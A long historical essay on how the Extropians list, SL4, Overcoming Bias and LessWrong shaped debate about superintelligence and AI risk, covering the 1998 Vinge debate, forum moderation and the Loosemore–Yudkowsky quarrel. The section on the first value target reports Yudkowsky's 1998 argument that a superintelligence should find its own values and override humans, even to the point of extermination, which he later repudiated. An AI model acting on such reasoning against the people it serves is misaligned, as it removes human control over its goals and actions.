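# How the Extropians list, SL4 and LessWrong shaped the debate about AI risk

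## The forums, the people and the questions they argued about

The Extropians list, SL4, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong were internet forums where amateurs and a few academics argued about machines more intelligent than people. The first began in 1991 and the last in 2009, and for most of the years between, universities and companies paid the subject little attention. The forums shared many members, and a dispute that broke off on one often resumed on the next.

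### From the Extropians list to LessWrong

The Extropians list began in 1991 as a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The Extropy Institute, a small organisation led by the philosopher Max More, ran it. More's *The Extropian Principles* (1996) lists the attitudes that members shared to varying degrees: boundless expansion, self-transformation, optimism, trust in technology, and "spontaneous order", by which he meant free markets and voluntary cooperation instead of central control. AI was one of many topics on the list, along with life extension, cryonics and space travel.

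Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer born in 1979, had joined the Extropians list as a teenager and wanted a narrower conversation. In 2000 he started SL4, a mailing list for people already at ease with the idea of superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised. Yudkowsky (2000) explained to the Extropians that a person's shock level depends on which ideas they can take in stride, not on which ones they have heard of.

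The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in human judgement, in November 2006. He and Yudkowsky were its main contributors. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts from it to seed LessWrong, a community blog and forum on reasoning and AI, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a safe superintelligence, founded LessWrong as a site about reasoning. According to the history page on the site's wiki, he had lost patience with correspondents on SL4 who, in his view, could not think clearly. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in), failed, and went back to research. When the research went more slowly than he had hoped, he decided to teach the skills of reasoning first and to find researchers among those who learned them. This is the site's own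 account, but an earlier message supports it. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky wrote to SL4 in April 2003 that his institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book on rationality.

That institute was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000, and its early tax filings give its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly", with a capital, was Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals stay beneficial to people as it improves itself. By 2013 the institute had softened its stated mission to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and it would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". On 30 January that year it announced its present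 name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a few weeks after it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Timelines also quotes the institute's description of LessWrong as a key venue for recruitment, so critics who brought their objections there were addressing readers the institute had partly gathered for its own purposes.

Besides Yudkowsky, four people appear often in the disputes. Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist at George Mason University, and he had been on the Extropians list since 1991. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, joined the list in the mid-1990s, became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has spent his career trying to build a general AI. He was the Singularity Institute's director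 of research for some years, though he disagreed with much of what it taught. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wrote *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), attacked the institute's ideas about what a superintelligence should value.

### The intelligence explosion

All of them started from an argument older than the internet. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the war, gave it its best-known form in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence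 explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument gives a reason to expect a chain of improvements but doesn't establish their pace, which depends on whether each step is easier or harder than the one before. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later redesign takes half as long as the one before, the whole series will be finished within two years, however many redesigns it includes. If each takes twice as long as the one before, the first ten will take 1,023 years. Good offered no measurement that favoured either case, and nobody on the forums had one.

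Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, brought the idea to a wider public in his essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993). He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he allowed for routes other than AI, including computer networks, close links between brains and computers, and biological enhancement. He added to Good's argument the claim that human forecasts fail once minds greater than human ones drive events, because a forecaster would have to anticipate what a more capable mind will do. Vinge called this point the Singularity. He also doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligence physically confined, because it would outthink its keepers.

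The term "Singularity" was loosely defined from the start. More's *Principles* describes it as a time of change so fast and radical that nobody can foresee life beyond it. This definition does not mention machines, and More attributed the expectation only to "some of us". The Extropians debated Vinge's essay in September 1998, and Vinge took part. The selection of posts from Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) shows that they had to argue over the meaning of the term as well as the forecast.

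### Three questions that recur

Nearly every later dispute is about one of three questions that Good and Vinge left open: whether and how fast superintelligence would come, what it should value, and who should decide.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed early on about how fast an AI's intelligence would rise. In a 2000 message about Friendly AI research, Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel pictured a slow rise, with the AI continuing to operate inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely or, failing that, to get him to "overdesign" for one anyway. Goertzel could agree to this without changing his forecast, because if a slow rise leaves time to correct mistakes and a fast one does not, a designer who is unsure has reason to prepare for the fast one. An opponent can answer that this preparation delays the work and leaves promising designs untried,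 which a sufficiently improbable danger does not justify, so the decision still depends on how likely a fast rise is.

Even a machine that is "docile", in Good's word, needs orders, and people are bad at writing down everything they care about. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots instructed to serve people and guard them from harm end up interfering in every part of life and lobotomising those who resist. The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi argued more generally in 1974 that to make a robot perfectly safe by building our purposes into it, we would need to know exactly what all those purposes are, including those that will arise in future circumstances. Choosing what a superintelligence should be built to pursue (the value target) is closely related to the engineering problem of making it pursue that target and nothing else. People on the forums often shifted from one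 problem to the other, and this caused some of their quarrels.

The politics of the Extropians list favoured leaving AI builders alone. In a 2000 thread titled *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky admitted that he was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about trusting the competence of whoever builds the first AI. But he thought any system of coercion would make things worse, and he appealed to his readers as fellow "free-enterprisers". All he could do, in his view, was write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first. His position matched the distrust of central control by self-appointed experts expressed in the *Principles*. It fits less well with his own forecast of a very fast rise of AI in one place, because the first builder's choice of values would then bind everyone else, and leaving builders alone would let one of them decide for the rest. If the rise were slow, many firms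 and governments would have time to react, and markets or laws could shape the result.

### A mailing list, a group blog, a forum with votes

The software partly shaped how people argued. A mailing list emails every message to every subscriber and gives none more prominence than another, so a tireless poster can fill as much of the day's reading as he likes, and the owner's main power is over who may join. When Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate list for "Singularitarians", he required his approval for each subscription. SL4 also had rules about subject matter. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the Extropians that it was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and that it preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. A list owner can hold back a message, stop a thread or expel a poster, but he cannot recall a message once it has gone out,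 because every subscriber already has a copy.

On a group blog, the editors choose who writes the posts, and everyone else comments underneath. An early snapshot of Overcoming Bias lists 21 contributors, according to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, including Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and several academic economists and philosophers. Outsiders could write posts by invitation, and the book of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky acknowledges guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Readers see the newest post first and have to open it to see the comments, which gives contributors a large advantage over their critics. The public copy is on one server, so whoever runs the blog can delete a post or comment for all readers at once.

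LessWrong ran on software modelled on Reddit, the discussion site. Timelines quotes a notice of 26 February 2009 that limited posting to administrators while the founders watched how threading and voting affected the tone of the comments. Registered users could write posts from 5 March, and readers' votes helped decide how visible each post and comment was. This gave readers part of the owner's power, because they could push a contribution out of sight without anyone forbidding it. Administrators could still remove contributions outright.

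### What survives of the record

The archives that record who argued what, and when, have large gaps, the largest at the beginning. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the Singularity Institute from 2011, collected the Extropians' posts in 2012 and believed that those from before 1998 were private by agreement among the subscribers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had written on several of these lists, copied the archive to a site that search engines could index and found that it held posts from 1996 and 1997.

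Messages from the time indicate that the list's public record starts in July 1996. On 25 July, More told the list that it had moved to a new server and that posts were now appearing in an archive. When a member asked about the old messages on 3 August, More (1996) replied that no archive existed for the first five years and that the current one was a couple of weeks old. Muehlhauser's private agreement probably belongs to those earlier years. Harvey Newstrom, whom Yudkowsky (1999) quoted in a reply on the list, recalled that it had once admitted only paying members and forbidden them to copy messages to anyone else. Yudkowsky had thought the list itself dated from 1996, and he responded with a tirade in capitals that compared the loss of the early messages to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

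Some of the early messages survived in private hands. Finney (1996), a list member since August 1991, mentioned that he had been rereading very old posts and might repost a few. He also thought the list was at or near its fifth birthday, which confirms 1991 as its first year. The official archive of the successor list starts in October 2003, according to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, and volunteers keep a copy of the older list's archive that runs from 1996 to 2003. A reader commenting under *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* estimated the gap between the two archives at about a year and a half, so much of 2002 and 2003 may be missing.

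Sources disagree about when SL4 began. Timelines dates its first message to 6 February 2000, whereas the LessWrong wiki says Yudkowsky created the mailing list and its chat channel "around 2001". The later date can't be right for the list, because the SL4 archive contains a reply dated 2 April 2000 from Greg A (2000), a subscriber who ran a software company, that quotes a list message of 12 March. The chat came later, since Yudkowsky announced the first one in February 2002. Timelines can be wrong too. It dates the launch of the Singularitarian list to 11 March 1999, but Yudkowsky's announcement of 5 April set the launch for 11 April.

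The missing first five years matter most for claims about who thought of something first. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses surprise at how much of the modern argument about AI and existential risk the list had already covered in 1996. The archive starts in July of that year, so some of those arguments may well be older. The only sources for anything earlier are people's memories, any mail they kept, and back issues of the movement's magazine, *Extropy*.

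## The Extropians list and the 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity

The public archive of the Extropians list holds some 130,000 messages from about 2,000 people. The members included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, the idea of building machines atom by atom. Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who worked on digital money, were also members, and people still name all three as possible inventors of Bitcoin. Most of the best-known members were libertarians. In 1999, Yudkowsky signed his messages with the lines "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity".

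### How libertarians ran a mailing list

These politics made the list awkward to run, because the Extropy Institute owned it and somebody had to step in when a discussion went bad. In June 1999 a few members flooded it with messages about guns. Greg Burch, a lawyer and the institute's vice president, banned the subject for two weeks from 12 June and said that anyone who raised it would lose their subscription for three months. In *Thank you*, More (1999) explained that the argument kept degenerating and put people off the list, and promised to enforce the ban.

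Enforcement took longer than some members wanted. On 15 June Harvey Newstrom implied that the writer of a message about guns would be removed for three months. Burch preferred to hear from the accused, consider what they had known and intended, and consult More before he removed anyone. He granted that the list was private property and that its officers could do as they liked with it, but he thought libertarians had to value due process because members were free to leave and arbitrary rulings would drive them out. He compared the members who reported violations to the private prosecutors of English common law.

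Yudkowsky supported the ruling and wanted it to set a precedent. As the list became better known, more newcomers arrived who did not know its core ideas, and he asked for an enforced limit on repeated arguments about fundamentals. He wrote that longtime members should explain the basics to novices but not argue about them. He built this preference into SL4 when he started it the next year.

The Extropians list was lightly moderated. When members complained about personal attacks in November 2001, Russell (2001), in *List Rules Part 1*, replied for the institute that "a spontaneous order of sorts" had always settled such quarrels, and that members favoured a hands-off policy except in extreme cases such as the gun dispute. Jeff Davis answered the same day that the written rules already forbade personal attacks and let the officers remove offenders without notice. He asked for a poll on what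 members wanted, and suggested that an officer could return an offensive message to its writer for redrafting. He also mentioned a member who had quit because his friends thought the extropians were "a bunch of fascists". This pointed to a weakness in Russell's evidence, since a consensus among remaining members leaves out anyone the policy has driven away.

Crocker's Rules, named after the list member Lee Daniel Crocker, make the reader responsible for any offence taken. Crocker imagined a scale from 1, where a speaker must apologise for even the slightest offence, to 10, where a speaker may be as inflammatory as he likes and listeners must tolerate it. He put society at 4 or 5 and himself at 8 or 9. In *Crocker's Rules*, Yudkowsky (1999) treated the idea as a personal vow that anyone could say anything to him, and that if he took offence it was his own fault. He expected to benefit because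 people could tell him unpleasant truths quickly and without padding.

The vow covers only what a person reads, so declaring it doesn't license them to be rude to others. Yudkowsky added that it did not oblige anyone to tolerate spam, and that members could still object that a message didn't belong on the list. When somebody argued that most people would fail to follow the rules, someone replied that the rules demanded unusual self-awareness and maturity, which it would be silly to assume in others. The vow does little for the hundreds of other people on a public list who read the insult but have waived nothing, and these were the readers Davis feared losing. The rules outlived the list. *Crocker's Rules*, an entry by the users "A legion of trolls" and "bogus" on the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes the vow as permission for other debaters to put conveying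 information ahead of sparing feelings.

### One essay and thirteen comments

In 1998, Hanson had tried a different way to improve discussions of the singularity, which wandered so much that nobody examined any one version closely. He hoped to fix this by limiting the discussion to Vinge's version. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, told the list that he had invited 34 people to comment in up to 1,500 words. Thirteen did, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge answered them, and the discussion then moved to the Extropians list, where anyone could join in for two weeks from 6 September.

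I. J. Good, Minsky, Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec were among those who did not comment. The economists Hal Varian and Brad DeLong did not comment either, so Hanson was the only economist among the thirteen who did. The other commenters included More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg and several science fiction writers.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge had described an "opaque wall across the future" and compared people's grasp of a posthuman world to a goldfish's grasp of ours. In his replies, he reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for some more years, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He denied that anything would become infinite. He had chosen the word "singularity" because in mathematics and physics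 it marks a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed.

### Whether anyone can see past the wall

Bostrom objected that calling the world after superintelligence unpredictable is a much stronger claim than admitting ignorance about it. The stronger claim means that nobody can know anything useful about that world, and people who believed it would have no reason to steer events towards a good outcome, because they couldn't tell which present actions would help. He thought it fairly safe to predict that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that if several independent ones competed, economic rationality would explain part of what they did.

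Hanson attacked the goldfish comparison, arguing that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people have a general language and can follow almost any idea given enough time and explanation. Even some very limited computer programs, he said, could already take in most of what people wanted to tell them if the explanation was detailed enough, and human groups manage systems that no single member understands. He therefore expected the view of the future to fade gradually into fog, as it always has, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used the "wall" to shut down analysis.

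Finney made a more modest case on the list, pointing out that even insects predict people at the level that matters to them. A butterfly's instincts amount to a crude model of the world in which large animals are a threat, and the model succeeds when the butterfly avoids people. Lice and cockroaches live off people without knowing what people think. By analogy, people might correctly predict some simple features of posthuman behaviour while missing nearly everything else, and Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution could supply such predictions. Selection favours whatever survives and spreads, however clever it is. But the analogy also allows for forecasts that are correct but of little use, such as those of a cockroach that has learned to avoid feet but knows nothing about poison.

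Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition, and that he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. He could imagine a superhuman whose conscious mind was no deeper than a person's but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because it did a vast amount of work unconsciously. He still believed the strong claim, but he defended only the weaker one, that progress would be harder to understand than before. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted this on 7 September and treated the question of unknowability as mostly settled. The format worked on this point, since a critic had raised an objection and the author had weakened his claim in reply.

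### The question of speed

Hanson then asked for an analysis to support Vinge's timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would grant that their descendants might build superhuman minds and an unimaginable world within a billion years, but Vinge expected the minds within decades and the transformation within a few years after that.

Vinge argued by analogy. Natural selection can test designs only in the real world, while people can simulate actions in their heads, which lets them adapt several orders of magnitude faster. Computers will run simulations faster than brains do, so they should bring a comparable jump. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over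 the past century without much change in growth.

Finney replied that the total amount of computing might still be too small to matter, but that it could later reach a threshold. If computers came to have thousands and then millions of times humanity's brainpower, and problem-solving methods as good as people's, problem-solving might grow in proportion. Hanson answered that even if computing power dominated the economy and kept growing at its then-current rate, the economy would double about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used trends since 10,000 BC to estimate that the world economy might move to a far faster mode of growth, but not for about a century and a half. A new technology could bring this forward only if it raised returns on investment almost everywhere.

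Vinge's message of 16 September repeated his two claims without answering these objections. It listed three possibilities: no singularity, a "soft takeoff" and a "hard takeoff". Takeoff means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a hard takeoff is an abrupt one. Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff from distributed computer systems. The second most likely was no singularity, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Hanson gave up the same day with the words "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes will come with superhumans, and that Vinge was unwilling to defend his opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen.

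Yudkowsky had offered to argue the case in Vinge's place, but Hanson had doubted that Yudkowsky's unusual assumptions could represent Vinge's. After Vinge's message, Hanson examined Yudkowsky's argument for explosive growth, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent one. It applied the fast version of Good's intelligence explosion to hardware. In the model, computers as capable as people take two years to double computer speed. The faster computers take one year to double it again, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

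The model assumes that doubling the speed of the researchers halves the time to the next doubling. Hanson found no sign of this in the record. The human population had tripled since 1930, but chips had not improved correspondingly faster. He also did not think that hiring twice as many chip designers next year would halve the doubling time. He asked whether anyone had figures on the number of researchers, but none appear in the selected posts. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. This had produced steady doubling, and he saw no reason for the doublings to come closer together.

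Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model as an illustration and did not consider it plausible. His real argument was that once technology can improve intelligence, progress speeds up further progress, and the pace of human history is no longer a guide. This is a fair reason to distrust extrapolation from the past, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point that the easiest improvements come first and later ones get harder. Yudkowsky ended with a prediction that no one could test at the time. Given computing power equal to a human brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could create a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

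Yudkowsky wrote at greater length elsewhere. *Singularity Analysis*, an unsigned web page that is apparently his, began as a response to the commenters. On the list he parodied the exchange in biblical verse, with each participant perceiving the singularity "after the profession of he who saw it": Vinge as a mathematician, Hanson as an economist, and himself as a "cognitive engineer" who exalted intelligence above everything. The parody was accurate about the dispute over speed, in which Hanson argued from growth statistics and Yudkowsky from the design of minds. They had not agreed on what evidence would decide between them. They resumed the debate on Overcoming Bias ten years later.

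### The first value target: let the machine find out

In his invited comment, Yudkowsky, then eighteen, also addressed what a superintelligence should value. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity, and that he would side with the Singularity if the two conflicted. His argument assumed that moral questions have true answers, as factual questions do. He argued that a superintelligence would be better than any person at finding those answers, more likely to be moved by them and better able to act on them. He concluded that people who don't know what is ultimately good should build something intelligent enough to work it out. If it then exterminated humanity, its reasons would be so compelling that its victims would agree with them if they had the same intelligence.

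He concluded from this that engineers should never give an AI arbitrary goals. If programmers order an AI to serve humans, its understanding of "serve" or "humans" may drift, and it will pursue the distorted order with full force. In his alternative design, which he called an interim goal system, every goal would rest on an argument about what is right, and an AI that found the argument faulty would lose the goal. He considered this safer because an error would leave the AI inert. But the design protects only against errors the AI recognises, so an AI that accepted a bad argument would keep running.

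Yudkowsky saw that his premise might be false. He wrote that if morality instead depended on the observer and came from evolution, he could be "suicidally wrong". He went ahead because he thought goals that might be rational should take precedence over goals that were certainly arbitrary.

In his comment in the same collection, Bostrom disputed the idea that a being that knows what is good will be moved to pursue it. He called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and choose some worthy purpose. People might behave that way, but a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. It could devote itself to turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, although Bostrom couldn't see why anyone would build one that did. He expected a superintelligence to keep the values its creators gave it unless they made a serious mistake, so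 he thought the way to predict the future was to ask what those creators would want. The fifteen list posts that Hanson selected do not pursue this disagreement, although it bears more directly on whether people survive than the debate about unknowability does.

Vinge also wrote that he distrusted Yudkowsky's conclusion because he found it appealing. Yudkowsky had declared the singularity both good and inevitable, and Vinge observed that many of the most successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true. Vinge hoped for a slow transition. He thought that two states racing to build a military superintelligence, and taking larger and larger risks in the final hours, might cause a real extinction.

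By the time he founded the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky had changed direction and was writing about Friendly AI. He described the change in a series of autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias in 2008. As a teenager, he wrote, he had admired intelligence so much that he credited it with every other virtue. He was also good at refuting other people's naive schemes for controlling an AI, and he took their failure as support for having no scheme. The change began when, as a precaution, he asked how to build an AI that would help people even if no objective morality existed. The technical problem was far harder than he had assumed, and working on it slowly undermined his belief that it would solve itself.

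In the same posts, Yudkowsky wrote that he had confused what is right with what would persuade any possible mind, and so had assumed that every sufficiently intelligent being would accept and obey a moral truth. Once he thought of an AI as a process that steers the world towards whatever outcomes it ranks highest, he saw that more intelligence would make it better at reaching those outcomes but need not change how it ranked them. He concluded that his original plan could have killed everyone. He wrote this account years later, when his institute depended on the opposite view, and people tend to remember such changes of mind as neater than they were, but its description of his earlier beliefs matches his 1998 comment. Bostrom had made much the same objection that year, so Yudkowsky could have read it well before he worked it out himself.

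### The same people in January 2026

More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, another prominent member of the old Extropians list, met online on 9 January 2026 to debate the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the debate, but its writer places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp" and often attributes an argument only to "other participants". It is therefore a better guide to the range of opinions than to who held each one.

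Max More stressed the danger of going without advanced AI, arguing that everyone alive is dying of old age and that such a system might prevent it. This is the old Extropian hope, and it fits his 1998 comment. He had expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of others. Some participants in 2026 likewise pictured people and machines coexisting through trade and mutual concessions. They preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to the perfect safety they thought Yudkowsky demanded. Vita-More remarked that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades and still were not aligned with one another.

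Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. It could kill people without hating them, simply because it had a use for their atoms. He illustrated this with an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Both he and Sandberg thought they might have invented this example, which is similar to Bostrom's park benches. Yudkowsky has also given up on Friendly AI, the programme he adopted in place of his first position. Nobody can inspect the inner workings of today's language models well enough to know why they do what they do, and he thinks aligning a superintelligence built the same way is nearly impossible.

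Other participants hoped that current models would help build a more transparent successor, or that people could keep pace by enhancing their own brains. Yudkowsky doubted that enhancement would solve the problem. His politics have changed as much as his view of machines. In 2000 he told the Extropians that coercion would only make matters worse. He now wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that break it, and he would consider the policy a success even if it led to a conventional war, as long as humanity survived.

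## SL4 and the exclusion of Richard Loosemore

SL4 was Yudkowsky's second attempt to found a better mailing list than the Extropians list. The first was the "Singularitarian" list of April 1999, for people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. When he announced it, he passed on three recurring complaints about the Extropians list: members spent too little time on what to do now, nobody talking there had the resources to do anything, and too many messages were poor.

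### From the Singularitarian list to SL4

Yudkowsky wanted the new list to attract internet tycoons, science fiction writers and AI researchers, and he based the entry standard on supply and demand. Because the movement had plenty of brains and little money, he would admit "any random millionaire" with a slight interest in the subject but hold enthusiasts without resources to the strictest standards of intelligence, manners and relevance. He did not plan to screen individual messages, but he would remove anyone who could not spell, reason properly or stay on topic, and gently refer them to the Extropians.

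The rules were meant to keep arguments short. After a member posted an article, someone could respond and the author could answer, but then the exchange had to stop. Anyone who wanted to continue could move to the Extropians list or post a counter-article of equal quality at least a week after the first. Members who spotted a fallacy were supposed to name it. Yudkowsky encouraged bystanders to say who was right, so that the winner could stop arguing without appearing to concede. Anyone who needed to know who had "won" could call a vote.

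The charter also excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle. Members could cite a moral principle only briefly, and only against a specific proposal. This suited the founder, who still thought that a superintelligence would work out for itself what was good, but it also ruled out any real discussion of what a superintelligence should value. SL4, which followed in 2000, was a discussion list and allowed the subject.

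SL4 takes its name from a scale in Yudkowsky's essay "Future Shock" (1999). Level 0 is the technology ordinary people live with. Level 1 includes virtual reality and hundred-year lifespans, and level 2 includes interplanetary exploration and medical immortality. Level 3 includes nanotechnology and human-level AI, and level 4 is superintelligence and the end of life as people know it. Yudkowsky meant the scale partly as advice on explaining such ideas. He thought a listener can usually cope with ideas one level above their own, but that a jump of two levels will frighten them.

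As a test for members, the scale measures how calmly they react to an idea. Someone can find superintelligence unremarkable and still reason badly about it, and a specialist may have good reasons for finding it absurd. The preference for advanced topics over basic ones had a similar weakness, because someone had to decide which questions were basic and therefore closed, and on SL4 Yudkowsky made that decision.

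Yudkowsky was also the Singularity Institute's research fellow, and he signed his list announcements with that title. In 2006 he used SL4 to circulate drafts of two papers he had written for the institute. When Bill Hibbard objected to one of them that June, Yudkowsky answered on SL4 and copied the reply to three other lists. Subscribers who criticised the drafts were therefore criticising the institute's main author, who could expel them from the list.

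### The Linda problem

Richard Loosemore was an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science. He later disputed the institute's claim that a superintelligence might misread its instructions. His quarrel with Yudkowsky began in spring 2006 in a thread about forecasts of the singularity, including those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Yudkowsky posted a section of *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), a chapter he was writing for a book edited by Bostrom. The section described a famous experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

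The experimenters described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked students which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, or that she was a bank teller. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the first. This breaks a rule of probability, because two things can never be more likely to be true together than either is alone:

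P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers and that 45 of those 50 are feminists. A woman picked at random from the thousand has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4.5% chance of being a feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called the students' error the conjunction fallacy. They attributed it to "representativeness", meaning that people judge how well a statement fits the description and report that judgment as a probability. This is a problem for forecasters because adding details to a story can make it more convincing but less likely to come true.

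On 3 May, Loosemore argued in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006) that the students had probably answered a different question. In ordinary conversation, people fill in what a speaker leaves out. If somebody offers "bank teller and feminist" and "bank teller" as alternatives, a listener will take the second to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. With the same invented numbers, 45 of the bank tellers are feminists and 5 are not, so the popular answer is correct. Loosemore thought that anyone who wanted the strict logical answer would have to spell out that Linda might or might not be a feminist.

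This explanation could not account for a second experiment in Yudkowsky's section, in which no student saw both options. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and gave higher estimates. Loosemore suggested that the first group had never thought of earthquakes and that the second had in effect estimated the chance of a deadly earthquake. He said that his interpretation would need testing and that somebody might already have done the experiment.

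If Loosemore was right about the floods, no student had contradicted himself. But the first group had still underestimated the danger, because a Californian earthquake was one possible cause of a flood in North America. A forecaster who overlooks a cause until someone mentions it has made a mistake, even if he hasn't contradicted himself, so Loosemore's explanation did little to defend the forecasts that had started the thread.

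His larger complaint was about the institute's view of the mind. He thought that people interpret questions with powerful mechanisms that are usually more useful than strict calculation. In his view, AI researchers who believed that thought should consist of probability judgements, and that human thinking was badly designed, might fail to notice evidence against that belief. He also defended futurists who offer several loosely connected lines of argument. He thought it would be churlish to attack these futurists for not multiplying their probabilities, since nobody can say exactly how far such arguments depend on one another.

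In a curt first reply, Yudkowsky called Loosemore's reading an old hypothesis that experiments had "disconfirmed a dozen ways from Tuesday", and told him to read the literature before making up his own interpretations. Loosemore protested that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was attacking. He said he had discussed these issues at length with Mike Oaksford, a psychologist of reasoning, and less with Oaksford's collaborator Nick Chater. He also listed other researchers who he thought would take his side.

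### What psychologists had found

Tversky and Kahneman had tested almost exactly the wording that Loosemore proposed. In one version of the problem in their 1983 paper, the second option said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. The share of students who got it wrong fell from 85% to 57%. So Yudkowsky was right that experimenters had thought of the objection long before. But the drop of about a third suggests that Loosemore's reading explains some of the wrong answers, so this result is too weak to support calling his hypothesis disconfirmed a dozen ways.

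The same paper described a test with dice that leaves no room for his reading. Students imagined a die with four green faces and two red ones, rolled twenty times. They had to bet on one of three sequences, and would win $25 if it appeared:

- RGRRR
- GRGRRR
- GRRRRR

The second sequence is the first with a G in front, so the first appears whenever the second does and is the better bet. Most students still bet on the second because it has a higher proportion of green. Nobody could take the first option to mean "RGRRR and not preceded by G".

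Loosemore tried this problem during the quarrel and told the list that he had picked the second sequence. He wrote that he had been in a hurry and had noticed the proportions of colours but not that one sequence was shorter. Yudkowsky replied on 25 August that this was the standard result and that Loosemore had also given the standard explanation for it, because judging by the proportions means judging by representativeness. He took this as proof that Loosemore had read nothing on the subject.

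Other evidence favoured the critics. In 1988 the psychologist Klaus Fiedler asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and the error rate fell from 91% to 22%. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued that people often take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and that asking about numbers of people removes the ambiguity. Collins (2019), in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, sets a later post by Yudkowsky beside this dispute between Gigerenzer and Tversky and Kahneman. In that post, Yudkowsky wrote that experiments are open to question, but that some amount of evidence should convince a doubter.

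Loosemore and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the value of mental shortcuts than they seemed to. Loosemore claimed that the literature treated the shortcuts as plain mistakes, whereas he saw them as essential parts of a system. Yudkowsky replied that researchers considered the shortcuts often useful and studied the errors to learn how the shortcuts worked. He added that the "fast and frugal" school focused mainly on their evolutionary usefulness. He said this to show that Loosemore did not know the field, but it also meant that a respectable version of Loosemore's view already existed there.

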